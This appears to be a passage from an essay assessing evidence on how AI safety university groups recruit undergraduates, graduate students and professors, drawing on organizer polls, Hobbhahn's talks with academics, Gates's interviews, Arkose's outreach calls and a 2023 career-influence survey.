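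Josh (Josh Thorsteinson) also wrote *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, which advises groups to visit professors who ignore emails. His group's first year shows how hard that advice can be to follow, though it was hardly a full trial of it.

The founders also tried to measure whether their introductory course changed anyone's plans. At the first and last sessions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The mean rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, and the median stayed at 3.5. This small rise may only reflect who answered the second time. If the same 16 people had answered both times, and the other six had averaged about 2.7 at the first session, the mean would have risen by the same amount without anyone changing their mind.

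Josh knows of about seven former participants who now work on AI safety, and guesses that the group influenced some of those decisions. He had expected more, given how much interest the group had attracted. Two attempts to get participants to do short research projects largely failed. Nobody completed a project in the first, and only two people turned up for the second.

Justice, the PhD student who led UBC's technical training, had already been through MATS. He said his background helped a lot with answering questions, but that anyone who had completed the exercises and knew the programming tools well could do the job. Leading the training took less of his time than the teaching assistant job he would otherwise have had. In general, though, he recommended that safety researchers do research instead of facilitating. Groups that rely on doctoral students to teach should account for the research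 time those students give up, because according to the argument from urgency, that time is the scarce resource.

### Learning from accounts with no comparison group

Accounts like these can show that an outcome is possible and roughly what it took. For example, eight conversations with professors can be enough to start projects and win a dean's support, while a demanding course that offers help only on request can lose nearly all its participants. Reports of failure are especially credible because organizers have little reason to invent them.

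It is much harder to tell whether a group caused its members' success. Lucy once mentioned AI timelines to a man in her dance class who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later got into MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. The group could count him as a success, but he might well have done the same without it. This problem is probably worse for graduate students and professors, because the skills that make them attractive recruits also make them more likely to enter the field without a group's help. Groups that collapse also rarely publish retrospectives.

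Even a full breakdown of Georgia Tech's placements would leave a good deal of doubt. For illustration, if 15 placements had come from that year's 126 technical places and degree level made no difference, we would expect about two of them to come from the 15 PhD places. If PhD students were twice as likely to succeed, we would expect three or four, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

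The break-even example depends on how much easier undergraduates are to persuade, which no group has measured. Organizers could start by recording each member's degree level, when they joined, how many hours organizers spent on them, and what they were doing two years later. They could also track the people they turned away. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech rejected 49 undergraduates, 16 master's students and 11 PhD students from its technical fellowship. The organizers call their selection noisy and believe they missed several great applicants for lack of room, so it would be fair to compare the applicants they narrowly rejected with those they narrowly accepted. One university has too few such applicants for a reliable answer, but Kairos could ask the dozens of groups it supports for the same records.

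## What polls and conversations with academics show

The best evidence on how hard it is to persuade graduate students and professors is indirect. It consists of a small poll of organizers, one doctoral student's account of talking to more than 100 academics, and surveys of researchers after one-on-one conversations about AI risk. Surveys of people who already work in the field also provide some evidence on undergraduate recruitment.

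### What organizers voted for

The 2024 guide from organizers of 13 groups drew on three rounds of discussion. In June, 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities met online. The guide's compilers then asked organizers at 11 universities to write separate two-page accounts of their groups, so that they would not simply adopt one another's opinions, and seven replied. In August, about 15 organizers at OASIS 3.0 voted on a list of claims based mainly on those accounts, and discussed eight of them. Four of the votes concerned whom to recruit and how.

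| Claim | For | Against | Wanted to discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Fellowships and projects should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 | All |
| Advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risks | 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if that means sounding gloomy | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |

Only 11 organizers voted on faculty outreach, which is a very small sample. If organizers in general were evenly divided, a random sample of 11 would still produce at least eight votes in favor about one time in nine. The vote was also about what groups do rather than how professors respond, so it can't show that more outreach would succeed.

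The compilers were "very confident" that graduate students are hard to attract, although the published list of votes doesn't include that claim. Most organizers had found it difficult, especially in groups with no graduate students as organizers or participants. Some suggested offering graduate students roles leading or mentoring others, such as running a fellowship, reading group or research team. Those with less time could give a talk about their own research. The guide also recommends separate activities for people who already know the subject well, or sorting introductory cohorts by machine learning experience. These ideas are plausible, since a doctoral student may gain little from a beginners' discussion, but the guide reports no test of them.

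Organizers voted three to one against prioritizing talent. The example in the question was a technical fellowship turning away a highly motivated applicant with no background in computer science or machine learning. The result is awkward for anyone who wants to put skilled researchers first. Organizers wanted more contact with professors, but most were not willing to exclude beginners to make room for experienced people.

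### How receptiveness changes with seniority

Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) gives a much closer view of academics' reactions. Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, counted between 100 and 200 conversations over several years, mostly with PhD students, ranging from short chats to invited talks. He and a colleague also presented a poster inviting questions about AI safety at two events for doctoral students, with about 150 and 200 participants. He helped start a local reading group, but closed it because sending people to online groups was more efficient.

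Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, but they were far from being able to contribute, and their goals could change completely before they were ready. PhD students could follow the technical arguments and usually wanted to hear more, but many had already committed to a research direction and saw no way to change it without substantial risk. Postdocs and professors, who have the shortest delay in terms of the break-even example, were the most dismissive, though they varied a great deal.

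Hobbhahn suggested three reasons for the professors' resistance: their standing depended on their current field, they had much more experience than the student talking to them, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. The last reason should be weaker now, after four more years of rapid progress. He also warned against treating the pattern as strong evidence, because he had spoken to only a handful of professors and some were intrigued.

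In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Age made little difference to whether they accepted the arguments for AI risk, though those who rejected the arguments were perhaps slightly younger. Researchers at higher-ranked universities and those with stronger citation records were more sympathetic. These are weak correlations from a small sample, and a larger survey that year suggested that early-career researchers were more concerned. Even so, an organizer shouldn't assume that a senior professor will be hostile.

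Academics who agree that AI safety is important may still not work on it, because they have careers to protect. A PhD student needs publications to graduate and more, preferably in prestigious venues, to get a good postdoc. In 2022 many academics considered AI safety too abstract or not quite serious, so working on it could damage a career. Hobbhahn found that even people who thought the problem very important, and knew they could help, rarely changed what they did. He knows of some, though, who entered the field because of these conversations. He also thinks it is worth informing those who don't, since academics review papers, teach the next generation and influence funding decisions.

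### How to approach a researcher

Hobbhahn's advice is to explain why some people work on AI safety instead of trying to convert the listener. In practice, his approach has four steps:

1. Open with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a neural network. One of his simpler openings asks what could go wrong if language models kept improving for ten years and nobody understood or could control the result.
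2. Take objections seriously, including those with obvious answers, because the listener may be thinking about the subject for the first time.
3. Send a paper afterwards. PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously, but a paper did not need to be peer-reviewed.
4. Offer several topics close to the person's current work and pursue the one that interests them most. A reinforcement learning researcher, who trains systems by rewarding them, could study how to design rewards that lead to the intended behavior. Someone who works on the capabilities of neural networks could try interpretability.

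Other evidence supports the technical emphasis. In a pilot study, Gates and a colleague showed introductory materials to 28 researchers chosen at random from authors at leading conferences. Their paper, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, reports that the researchers preferred technical material written for a machine learning audience, usually by people in that field. In Gates's earlier interviews, researchers who might consider working on alignment commonly asked for specific problems that suited their existing skills.

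A weakness of the fourth step is that some people will describe their existing research as safety work without changing it much, as Hobbhahn admits he once did. He recommends pointing this out politely, and asks what problem the research addresses, why that problem matters for safety, and how the method would help. A group that judges its outreach by the number of faculty projects needs to ask the same questions to avoid counting research that has only been relabeled.

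Hobbhahn also generally avoided mentioning extinction unless someone asked, because people took him less seriously when he brought it up. This is compatible with the organizers' vote of 9 to 0.5 for mentioning catastrophic risk openly, because they were voting on how a group should advertise itself, while Hobbhahn was deciding how to begin a conversation. The organizers also voted 8 to 3.5 against the gloomier kind of candor. A group can state its concerns clearly on its website and still begin a meeting with a professor by discussing interpretability. If the professor asks why students care so much about the subject, the group should answer frankly.

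The University of Buenos Aires group initially presented its course as being about the risks and effects of AI on society, and gradually introduced catastrophic risk through the readings. A physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular participant and found that AI safety covered far more than she had expected.

Opening with technical arguments doesn't suit every academic. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, mostly agreed with him but found conservative academics quite responsive to arguments about extinction. The commenter also described psychologists and anthropologists who were excited to hear that AI should be aligned with human values, because they studied them. When they asked whether safety researchers would want to work with them, the commenter had to say probably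 not. Groups that invite professors from other departments therefore need something for them to do.

A more recent experiment shows that talking directly about extinction can persuade some audiences. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares himself gave the talk, which was based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts on the arguments raised theirs.

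The 25 academics and university staff in the sample responded much like everyone else. But only eight of them were faculty or academic researchers, and everyone in the sample had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone intended to change their work, which Hobbhahn's conversations usually did not lead academics to do.

### From conversations to different work

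Gates contacted 86 of the interviewees again five to six months later, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about a dozen people) had done something new at work because of it. None of that dozen had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so an organizer who follows up only with the most enthusiastic professors may miss some who would act.

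Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered one-on-one calls to experienced machine learning researchers and engineers, including PhD students and professors. It spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. A typical call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of participants had only one. Arkose found 179 of them by emailing researchers with papers accepted at leading conferences. Only 2.3% of the people it emailed responded. At that rate, a student group that emailed 40 professors and 200 PhD students could expect five or six replies.

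Georgia Tech's meetings with about eight professors suggest that students may do better on their own campus, where they can attend a professor's lecture or knock on the door. They also have a much shorter list of people to contact. Arkose's response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after a change of director, partly because Arkose had already written to the most promising people and partly because the new director's time zone was less convenient for American researchers.

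Cold emails reached people who were new to the subject. By Arkose's assessment, 46% of the professionals it found this way had no knowledge of AI safety, and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Many of these researchers had published at the field's main conferences without finding AI safety, which partly answers the worry that skilled researchers who join a group would have found it anyway.

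The effect of Arkose's calls is less certain. Of the participants who gave feedback, 78% reported that the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but only 52% gave feedback, so the 78% represents about 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. They also answered immediately after the call, so they were predicting their own behavior. In an earlier set of 86 responses, 62% expected to move up to three months faster and 14% between three and 12 months faster. Three people reported a significant change in their career path.

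Evidence of later action comes from very few people. When Arkose applied for more funding after 223 calls, it had 12 responses to its six-month survey. Five of those people had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Getting a professor to start safety research even slightly sooner could still be valuable. In the Center for AI Safety's model, a professor's hour is worth ten of a scientist's, so three extra months of a professor's safety research would equal two and a half years of a scientist's. At about $1,000 a call, that would be good value, but only if the professor did the research.

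Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. Funders gave it little or no feedback, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked. Its staff had acknowledged that a mid-career change of direction might be too much to expect after a single call. A student group has an advantage because it can meet the same professor many times.

The professional risk that discouraged Hobbhahn's contacts has probably fallen since 2022. Arkose emphasized to professors that safety research could appear at top conferences and win grants, and often mentioned funds open at the time. The research nonprofit FAR.AI has also held large meetings alongside the main machine learning conferences. Its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) attracted more than 300 researchers, and its *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) drew nearly 200 people from universities, companies, governments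 and safety organizations. Academics can now find colleagues in the field, though attendance figures don't measure how many attendees changed their research.

### The survey behind student pipelines

Supporters of broad student recruitment often argue from the experience of people who already have careers in the field. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, for example, cites a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey in which university groups were the most common career influence on people working on catastrophic risks. Asya Bergal, who works on the team that ran the survey, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

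The team asked people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Of 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group. The next most common answer was 80,000 Hours, with 66. The result is impressive because the question was open-ended, so respondents could have named anything, including a partner or their own curiosity.

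Bergal acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do field-building themselves. Respondents also knew a major funder of such programs was asking the questions, which may have influenced their answers. The results mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism. Few dedicated AI safety groups existed then, so many of the 82 were probably thinking of an effective altruism group.

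The published results do not separate undergraduates from graduate students. Even if most of the 82 had joined as undergraduates, that could be because groups recruited more undergraduates. The survey also began with people who had entered the field or were likely to, so it can't show what share of a group's members ever enter it.

Bergal also collected career stories, choosing people whose work she considered valuable. Adam Kaufman joined Harvard's reading group, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, and took time off from college to work there. Ryan Kidd helped run an effective altruism group in Queensland during his physics PhD and now directs MATS. He ranked that group as the most important influence on his career.

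Hobbhahn's story, also in the collection, could support either side. Someone gave him a book about superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, paused his PhD, joined MATS in early 2023, and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. Early contact led him to start a safety organization, but only after about eight years. He credits personal grants with removing his worries about leaving a stable career, so a student group might do more for a hesitant PhD student by helping with a grant application than by repeating the argument for AI risk.

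Newer recruits may not need eight years. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who start seriously studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and favored putting less effort into early recruitment. Another replied that some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative likewise considers it fairly common for the most talented students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. Nobody has published data on how often this happens, or on whether those students were already skilled researchers when they joined.
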